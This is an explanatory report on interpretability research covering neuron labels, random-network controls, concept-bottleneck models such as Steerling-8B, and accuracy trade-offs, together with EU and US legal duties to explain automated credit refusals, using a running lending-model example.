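Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to try to work out how it computes its outputs. A feature is a pattern of this activity that may correspond to an idea. It can be a single neuron, whose activity is a number for each word the model reads, or a combination of neurons. A large model has far too many features for people to examine, so a language model usually labels them. It reads passages in which a feature is very active and proposes a short description of what the passages have in common.

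To score a label, a second language model reads it along with new text and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The researcher compares the predictions with the actual activity, often by calculating the correlation. Suppose the label is "words about lending":

| | The | bank | approved | her | mortgage | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
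| Actual activity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.96, so the label seems excellent. For the next sentence, "The heron left the river bank", the second model predicts zero for every word, but the feature's activity on "bank" is 10. Over both sentences, the correlation drops to 0.72. The mistake couldn't show up in the first sentence because "bank" appeared there only in the financial sense.

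*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) used several tests on neurons in one Qwen model. In one, a language model used only a neuron's label to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, the label "US states" would do almost as well as "Colorado", because random text seldom mentions any state.

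Their other tests are harder to pass with a vague label. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the label. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also had a language model write new passages from the labels, and these passages activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

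### Random networks and rival accounts

A high score may show very little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on models whose weights were random numbers. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In many settings, the labels for the random models' features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features.

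A random network has learned nothing, but its activity still depends on the words it receives, and a feature that happens to respond to one common word is easy to label. The labels may therefore be accurate in both random and trained networks. The similar scores show that researchers can't use the average score to tell whether they have found something the model learned, but they don't show that the trained model's labels are wrong. The control serves the same purpose as scrambling a network's weights to test saliency maps.

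*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares such results with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some succeeded by chance. The paper recommends that researchers test each finding about a network against a specific alternative account of the computation. That alternative could be a random network, or another way the trained network might work.

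*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and others, 2025) finds that even strict tests may not identify a single explanation. Many incompatible explanations of the same network can predict its behaviour and also match what happens when researchers alter its internal activity.

For example, suppose a tiny network in the lending model computes max(A, B), which is 1 if an applicant has a steady income or large savings. The network has three internal units: *a* is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, *b* is 1 if the applicant has large savings, and *both* is 1 if the applicant has both. The output is *a* + *b* − *both*.

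One researcher concludes that the network adds the two features and corrects for the overlap. To test this, she sets *both* to 0 for applicant 1, and the output rises from 1 to 2, as she predicted. Another researcher concludes that the network computes whether the applicant has neither feature. He finds the result in a combination of the three units, 1 − *a* − *b* + *both*, which is 1 for applicant 2. When he changes the units so that the combination falls to 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, as he predicted.

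Both researchers have altered the network and confirmed their predictions, but they describe different steps. Looking for another equally accurate model wouldn't help, because they disagree about a single network. An observer might reasonably prefer the first account because each quantity in it has its own unit, but the experiments don't require that preference.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* acknowledges that whether the conflict matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the lender only wants to predict the output, either account is enough. One account that fits is not enough to guarantee that a model will never use an applicant's sex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a confirmed mechanism may be only one of several that produce a behaviour, so blocking it may leave the others in place.

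### Are single neurons understandable?

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons are good units for explaining a language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) had argued that they are not, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this were a major reason researchers developed sparse autoencoders.

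Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all changed.

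Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Cammarata regards these as offshoots of one idea. A stricter reader could count several ideas, or ignore the weak activity and count one, and no experiment on the neuron can settle which interpretation is right.

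*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, uses a different criterion, which considers what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so it has one simple effect even though the subjects that activate it seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view, but the 1% is a share of cases, whereas the 90% is a share of neurons.

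Even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation that uses thousands of them may be unreadable. Tigges and colleagues reported that their model needed few neurons at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activity they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

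Preserving the model's predictions in general takes 286,000 neurons, and nobody could read that many labels to find out why the model produced one word. A narrower question may need far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) finds that describing a model's computations takes about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder features, so the large number of neurons is not a reason to go back to autoencoders.

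Researchers can also judge explanations by how useful they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who only needs a detector would usually choose the classifier, but one with no labelled examples might choose the neurons.

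testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls a more ambitious aim, which is to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The label "words about lending" failed on the first sentence about a river, and a label that fits billions of ordinary words could fail in the same way on an unusual prompt. To test for this, researchers would have to fix their labels in advance and then predict how the model behaves on kinds of text that they had deliberately left out.

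## Whether understandable models must be less accurate

A lender could avoid many problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, write that developers often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and opaque ones. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), other researchers think this conflict is uncommon in practice.

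### Simple models and simple explanations

Simplicity can cause two problems, either of which can occur without the other. A simple model may predict outcomes less accurately than a complex one, and a simple explanation may be less faithful to the complex model it describes.

Suppose the lender keeps its formula, 0.1 + 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.2·C, but explains it with an additive rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each feature. Across the eight possible combinations of features, the best-fitting additive rule is

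0.25 + 0.3·A + 0.3·B + 0.2·C

| Applicant has | Lending model | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor savings | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Steady income only | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Large savings only | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.85 |

*Scores without a clean payment record, which adds 0.2 in both columns.*

The rule is wrong by 0.15 for every applicant, and no additive rule can have a smaller maximum error. Under any additive rule, the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the scores for "income only" and "savings only". In the lending model, those totals are 0.8 and 1.4. The four errors have to make up the difference of 0.6, so at least one must be 0.15 or more.

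The additive rule is misleading as an explanation in the same way as applicant 1's Shapley values, because it suggests that losing the savings would lower the score by 0.3 points. But it works well as a replacement for the lending model, because it approves exactly the same applicants. If the lender adopted it, savings really would be worth 0.3 points. The replacement would be worse only if the lender also used the scores for something else, such as setting interest rates.

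A readable model doesn't have to be additive, either. A short decision tree could check whether the applicant has a steady income and, if not, whether they have large savings. It would make the same decisions and also show that income and savings are substitutes.

### Why noisy data may favour simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models too complex to follow. She supports this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) with an argument about the Rashomon set, the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If that set is large and varied, it likely includes some simple models.

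The argument applies to noisy data, where people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Suppose the lending model's score is the true probability of repayment and all eight combinations of its three features are equally common. Even a neural network that learned every probability exactly from those features would predict only 80% of outcomes correctly, and the additive rule is just as accurate.

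Noise also makes a model's measured error vary more, so a complex model that fits the training data closely tends to do worse on new data. The analyst then has to switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform about equally well. For instance, a smoother curve near a good but complicated one may predict almost as well.

Rudin gives two conditions for this to work. The data must be noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set, and simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones well enough. Nobody can assume that the approximation will be good enough on a new dataset. Under the theory, an accurate simple model is likely to exist, but an analyst still has to look for it.

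The answer also depends on what counts as simple. Leo Breiman, who believed in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin objects that Breiman was grading trees built by his own algorithm, which used rules of thumb. Current algorithms can find much better small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin also counts generalised additive models as simple. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent.

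Some of Rudin's evidence comes from work on New York City's power grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

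Another example comes from Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, who replied to Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm and cites similar results on newer credit data. These cases show that a readable model can match a complex one on real problems, but they don't show how often.

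### How the models compare in practice

*XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven tabular datasets, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. XGBoost, the most accurate opaque model on most of them, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The scores below are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every class equally and is 1 for perfect predictions.

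| Dataset (abbreviated) | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On five of the seven datasets, either the logistic regression or the decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost. On the other two, CO and GE, the better of these models fell short by 0.098 and 0.190. The logistic regression did very badly on some datasets where the tree did well, which supports Rudin's view that linear models are too narrow a test of simplicity.

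Rudin's theory predicts smaller gaps on noisier data. The gaps are smaller on CR, CH and AD, where even XGBoost makes many errors, than on the three datasets where it scores above 0.9. GE is the exception, with the lowest scores and the largest gap. However, low scores don't prove that the data are noisy, because a task can be difficult for other reasons.

The paper describes its own neural network, XNNTab, as fully interpretable. XNNTab scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets. But it relies on features found by a sparse autoencoder, so a reader has to trust the descriptions of those features.

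Explainable boosting machines are additive models that can also include terms for pairs of features. With one such term, they could reproduce the lending model exactly, because max(A, B) equals A + B − A·B. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds them competitive with XGBoost on widely used datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numerical values. The "interpretability tax" the study describes is the longer training time of methods that search for models with few parts.

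*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees such as XGBoost generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, so matching a neural network there is a fairly easy test for a simple model. Boosting also makes decision trees much more accurate but harder to understand. The accuracy gap between understandable and opaque models varies, though. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount.

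Images and text have little noise to limit what a complex model can gain. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields.

A lender with a table of applicant features should therefore start with a readable model and require anyone who proposes a complex model to show that it is more accurate on the lender's own data. Even a small improvement may matter, because across 100,000 applications, one more percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions.

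### Readable decisions for only some people

A developer can also combine the two kinds of model in a hybrid, which uses readable rules for some cases and sends the rest to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example trained on the COMPAS dataset. The model predicts that defendants aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend, applies two more rules of this kind, and sends everyone else to a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

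A hybrid model, which uses readable rules for some cases and a black box for the rest, may apply its rules to some groups more often than others. Suppose a lender uses a readable rule to approve everyone with a steady income and a black box to decide all other applications. If 90% of applicants over 40 have a steady income but only 50% of younger applicants do, the rule's coverage of the two groups differs by 40 percentage points. Jabbar Zare and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between demographic groups when both parts of a hybrid model handled many cases. They reduced these differences by adding a limit during training, with little effect on accuracy.

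Equally accurate hybrid models can also differ in which people their rules cover. Whether a loan applicant gets a readable decision or a black-box one might then depend only on which model the lender chose.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Developers can give a neural network a readable layer instead of replacing the whole network. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, converts the input into concepts that people recognise and then computes the output from those concepts. A lender's network could use an applicant's bank statements to estimate whether the applicant has a steady income, large savings and a clean payment record, then add up the points for each to produce a score. A loan officer could see how much each concept contributed to the score.

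But the concept's label may not describe everything the network uses it for, a problem researchers call concept leakage. In an example from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a variable labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. Similarly, the lender's "steady income" variable might be slightly higher for men than for women with identical payslips. The explanation would correctly report how many points the variable contributed, but part of that contribution would depend on the applicant's sex.

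### Steerling-8B

The same paper, published in August 2026, applies this approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Its authors work for Guide Labs, the company that develops the approach and offers the model through its own product. They built a library of 33,732 labelled concepts, used another model to mark where these occur in the training text, and trained Steerling-8B to recognise them. Steerling-8B also learned 101,196 concepts that have no label from the library.

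A language model gives a score to every word it could write next. In Steerling-8B, this score is a sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The sum is exact because the network's last step only multiplies and adds, so each concept's contribution can be computed separately. To keep explanations manageable, the model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time.

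Steerling-8B also avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs in deletion tests, because it was trained to fill in words replaced by a special symbol.

To measure any loss in performance from the concept layer, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it. The training computation varied by up to a factor of about 50 within each type, and by about four orders of magnitude across all these models and Steerling-8B.

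The paper then estimates that ten times as much computation reduces the prediction error, or loss, of ordinary left-to-right models by 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the type Steerling-8B belongs to, the estimated reductions are 11% and 15%. The paper concludes that the concept layer worsens performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale.

The faster improvement with the concept layer is probably misleading, as the paper acknowledges. All the models used the same concept library, so the layer made up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which made the improvement from smaller to larger models look faster. Steerling-8B also used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in the comparison, and its loss was slightly higher than predicted (2.72 against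 2.61). The most direct test would have been to compare Steerling-8B with a version without the concept layer, but the paper reports no such version.

It instead compares Steerling-8B with models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Base version (7 benchmarks) | Instruction-tuned version (6 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
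| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| *Average of the other models* | *57.8* | *45.4* |

*Average benchmark scores, in percent.*

Guide Labs describes the base version of Steerling-8B as within roughly 10% of the other models on average, and the table gives a gap of 11%. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the gap is 26%. Among the base versions, Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but it would trail both if one test of school mathematics were left out. The comparison shows that a language model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but not how much of the gap comes from the layer, because the models also differ in their training data and computation.

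### What the unlabelled part leaves unexplained

An exact sum can still explain very little, because the remainder is whatever the concepts fail to account for, even if that is the whole score. The paper therefore reports how much of the score comes from concepts, which is 87.6% for the base version and 89.3% after instruction tuning. But these figures count labelled and unlabelled concepts together.

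Suppose a lender's version of the model gives the word "refuse" a score of 5. If labelled concepts contribute 4, unlabelled ones 0.5 and the remainder 0.5, concepts account for 90% of the score, and a loan officer can read most of the explanation. If labelled concepts contribute 0.5 and unlabelled ones 4, concepts still account for 90%, but the officer can read almost none of the explanation. Someone could try to label the unlabelled concepts after training, but those labels would need the same tests as labels for neurons.

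Guide Labs tried removing the remainder from a smaller model. This raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition, but accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%, so Guide Labs kept the remainder. At least in that experiment, making the model more interpretable reduced its accuracy.

The sum also covers only the network's last step. It might show that a concept such as "financial risk" contributed to a refusal, but not how the earlier layers assigned that concept to this applicant. The paper does not claim to explain every part of the network.

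### Do the labels mean what they say?

Guide Labs tested its concept labels with people. Nine participants saw lists of words that occur unusually often in text marked with a concept, without seeing the label. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses, and judged the list borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different labels fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the labels came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Guide Labs' labels averaged 3.98, labels written by other participants 3.50, and labels from similar concepts 2.72 or less.

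This is good evidence that the labels describe the word lists, at least for the small sample tested. But the lists came from the annotated text, not from Steerling-8B's internal variables, so a label could fit its word list perfectly even if the model's variable also contained information about gender.

Guide Labs also tested the model more directly. A language model rated how well each label in a sample matched the words that the corresponding variable made most likely, and the average for the base version was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs then strengthened individual concepts while the model was writing. Another automated rating, of how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.03 to 1.07, and to 1.25 after further training. The variables therefore have some of the effects their labels suggest, but a variable with a small amount of leaked information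 could still pass both tests.

Guide Labs tried to limit leakage by sometimes replacing the model's own concept estimates with the training labels, which gives the model less opportunity to store other information in its estimates. But the training labels came from an automated annotator, and when a language model rated how well the annotator's labels fitted new text, the average rating was only 2.94 out of 5.

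A lender could test for leakage by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the values of the "steady income" variable. If the values differed, the label would be incomplete. The lender would have to repeat the test for age, ethnicity and any other worrying trait, and could still miss information that the model infers from details such as the applicant's job.

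Even a perfectly labelled model might not help its users. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who could see a simple model's coefficients were worse at correcting one of its obvious mistakes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* also cites a study of public policy problems that found interpretable models no more explainable than black boxes. A lender that adopts a readable formula doesn't have to check whether a separate explanation matches it, but still has to test whether loan officers can predict the formula's decisions and notice its errors.

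## What the law requires of an explanation

EU and US laws both require a lender to explain its refusals, even if it uses a readable formula. The laws differ in which decisions they cover and in how they describe a good explanation.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Required quality | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for an automated decision, to the person affected | Concise and intelligible; describes the procedure actually applied | Data protection authorities, courts |
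| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, to the consumer | Clear and comprehensible | National authorities, courts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The developer, to the organisation using the system | Sufficient to interpret and oversee the system | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | Clear and meaningful | National authorities |
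| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | Accurately describes the factors scored | Federal agencies, courts |

None of these laws names a metric or sets a passing score. Anyone testing an explanation for compliance first has to translate the legal wording into a measurement.

### The GDPR and the case of CK

The GDPR entitles people to see the personal data that organisations hold about them. People subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words created a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they did in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

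A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company gave no further information, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because they considered that the company had met its duty to explain.

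CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

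The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using CK's data to reach the result, even if the model is complicated. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

The word "actually" makes this a requirement of faithfulness. Applicant 2 has only a clean payment record, so if the lender says that a short employment history caused the refusal, it breaks the rule, however plausible the letter sounds. Intelligibility is a separate requirement, and a lender can test it only with people. The lender's own formula is faithful by definition, but many applicants could not work out from max(A, B) that either a steady income or large savings would have been enough.

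The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which an authority with access to the model can check by running the model on the altered data. For example, the lender could write to applicant 2 that either a steady income or large savings would have led to approval.

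That sentence may not be enough, because the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The sentence doesn't mention the payment record, which added 0.2 to applicant 2's score. The lender could fix this by adding that it also considered the payment record, which counted in the applicant's favour but could not secure approval. With a model that uses hundreds of features, the lender would have to choose which variations to report, and the Court gave no guidance on that choice.

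The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, states the duty slightly more broadly: people must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them. The judgment supports this reading, because a company can hardly explain the procedure it applied without explaining how it used the data.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal such a secret. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

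The ruling does not require companies to give people enough information to check for themselves that an explanation is true. CK might receive a short description while a judge examines the formula behind it. The judge, but not CK, could then compare the description with the model.

Article 15(1)(h) is limited to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court treated a credit score as such a decision when the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. A scoring company such as Dun & Bradstreet can therefore owe an explanation even if another company refuses the contract. But if a loan officer weighs the lending model's score against other evidence and makes a real decision, the lender may not owe applicant 2 an explanation under this article.

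### Consumer credit in the EU

A newer law closes much of that gap for borrowers. Article 18(8) of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness using automated processing of personal data, so the duty to explain remains even if a loan officer takes part. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and it has applied since 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament.

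The consumer can demand human intervention from the lender. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The review need not lead to a loan. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and tell them how to contest the decision.

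The explanation has to cover the "logic and risks" of the automated processing, along with its significance and its effects on the decision. Under recital 56, the explanation should also include the main variables. Recitals are introductory statements that guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves, so a consumer who wants the list of variables has a good argument for getting it but no explicit right to it. "Risks" is also open to interpretation. For example, the lender might tell applicant 2 that the model considers only three facts and can misjudge someone whose circumstances are unusual.

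Other parts of Article 18 make an explanation easier to check. Lenders must document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used, so an authority can compare the explanation with those records. Lenders may not use health data or information from social networks, or rely only on a consumer's credit history. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and marks the applicant down for payments to a cancer clinic. An explanation citing "irregular spending" would be plausible but would hide the breach of the law that a faithful explanation would reveal.

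The details may vary from country to country, because an EU directive binds members only as to the result and lets each country choose how to achieve it (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2023).

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems. Developers must prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic and performance (Article 11). They must also give the organisations that use the system instructions on its limits, how to interpret its output and how people should oversee it (Articles 13 and 14). Organisations that use the system to support decisions must give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the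 main elements of the decision (Article 86).

These duties require different evidence. A developer could show that an explanation method is faithful and still have no evidence that loan officers can use it to oversee the model. Article 14 concerns what people can do with the system, so the relevant test would be whether officers notice its errors. For Article 86, the lender would have to test whether refused applicants understand what part the model played in the decision.

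Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. A consumer who is refused a loan will therefore often rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. The article matters more for other high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, especially if a person makes the final decision.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The postponement doesn't automatically extend to Article 86, because that article is in the Act's provisions on remedies, not in the chapter with the duties for high-risk systems. Lenders therefore need to check its date separately.

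### Adverse action notices in the United States

US law has required lenders to give reasons for unfavourable credit decisions since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send an adverse action notice with the specific principal reasons. The duty applies whether a model or a person made the decision.

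The regulator's official interpretation is unusually explicit about faithfulness. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may name only factors the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. A letter to applicant 2 about a short employment history would therefore be unlawful in the US too.

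The interpretation demands less in other ways. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could tell applicant 2 that the reasons were "income" and "savings" without mentioning that improving either one would have been enough. That notice would be accurate, but the applicant might conclude that both had to improve. Following the Court of Justice's suggestion about varied data would lead to a more useful notice in this case.

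The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew them in May 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance. This removed a clear statement of how the regulator reads the law, but the statute, Regulation B's notice requirements and the official interpretation all remain, and none of them exempts complex models.

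In 2026, the Bureau also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could break the rule even if the lender had not intended the harm. Treating applicants differently because of a trait such as sex or race is still illegal. Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and that this works mainly against such direct discrimination. The rule change therefore leaves that reason for accurate notices in place. States can add their own requirements, and Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

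### What the US rules leave open

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The lender first groups related inputs into factors it can name in the notice. For example, several measures of credit history might become one factor. The lender then chooses an approved profile as a reference and computes each factor's Shapley value, which is the average effect of changing that factor from the reference's value to the applicant's, over all orders in which the factors could be changed. The factors with the largest values become the reasons.

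Shanklin and colleagues asked which of these choices the legal setting supports. The rules require the lender to explain its own model and forbid it from naming factors outside that model, but they don't specify which applicant to use for comparison. The official interpretation allows any method and gives two examples. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

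Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at a favourable level (the 75th percentile) on every input, which may be far above what approval requires. The purpose of the notice is a convincing reason to use a closer reference, but the law does not require one, since the second official example uses all applicants as the reference.

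Both official examples suit a traditional scorecard, which gives separate points to each factor. The lending model has no separate points for income and savings, because they share one term. The lender could instead compare applicant 2's features with those of people who only just passed. Suppose 80% of those people have a steady income and 30% have large savings. Applicant 2 has neither, so the shortfall is larger for income, and the notice lists income first. In a town where large savings were more common than a steady income among those people, the notice would list savings first, although the model and applicant 2 would be the same.

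A lender can avoid the conflict between income and savings by combining them into one factor called "financial resources". That factor receives the whole difference of 0.6 between applicant 2 and any of the three approved profiles that score 0.9. Combining them loses some useful information, though, and the lender would have to consider whether "insufficient financial resources" is still specific enough for Regulation B.

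The rules also don't specify how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's predicted risk only when both are present. Overdue payments and recent credit inquiries each raise it independently.

| Factor | Average over all orders | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
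| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name overdue payments and credit inquiries, because averaging splits the other two factors' joint effect of 4 into two smaller shares. But the applicant would benefit most from correcting either of those other two factors. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

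Ranking factors by how much improving each one alone would help doesn't always work either. Suppose either a short credit history or high credit use is enough to cause the extra risk of 4, and the applicant has both. Fixing only one would change nothing, so both factors would score zero and the notice might mention neither. Averaging works better here because it gives each factor 2.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't specify which of these approaches to use. It requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal but doesn't define a principal reason when several factors produced the refusal together. Averaging makes sense if a principal reason is the factor with the largest share of responsibility. If the notice is supposed to help people find errors and improve their applications, the lender needs a further argument for averaging. An auditor who tests notices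 with one approach could fail a lender that had carefully followed the other.

### Matching explanation methods to legal duties

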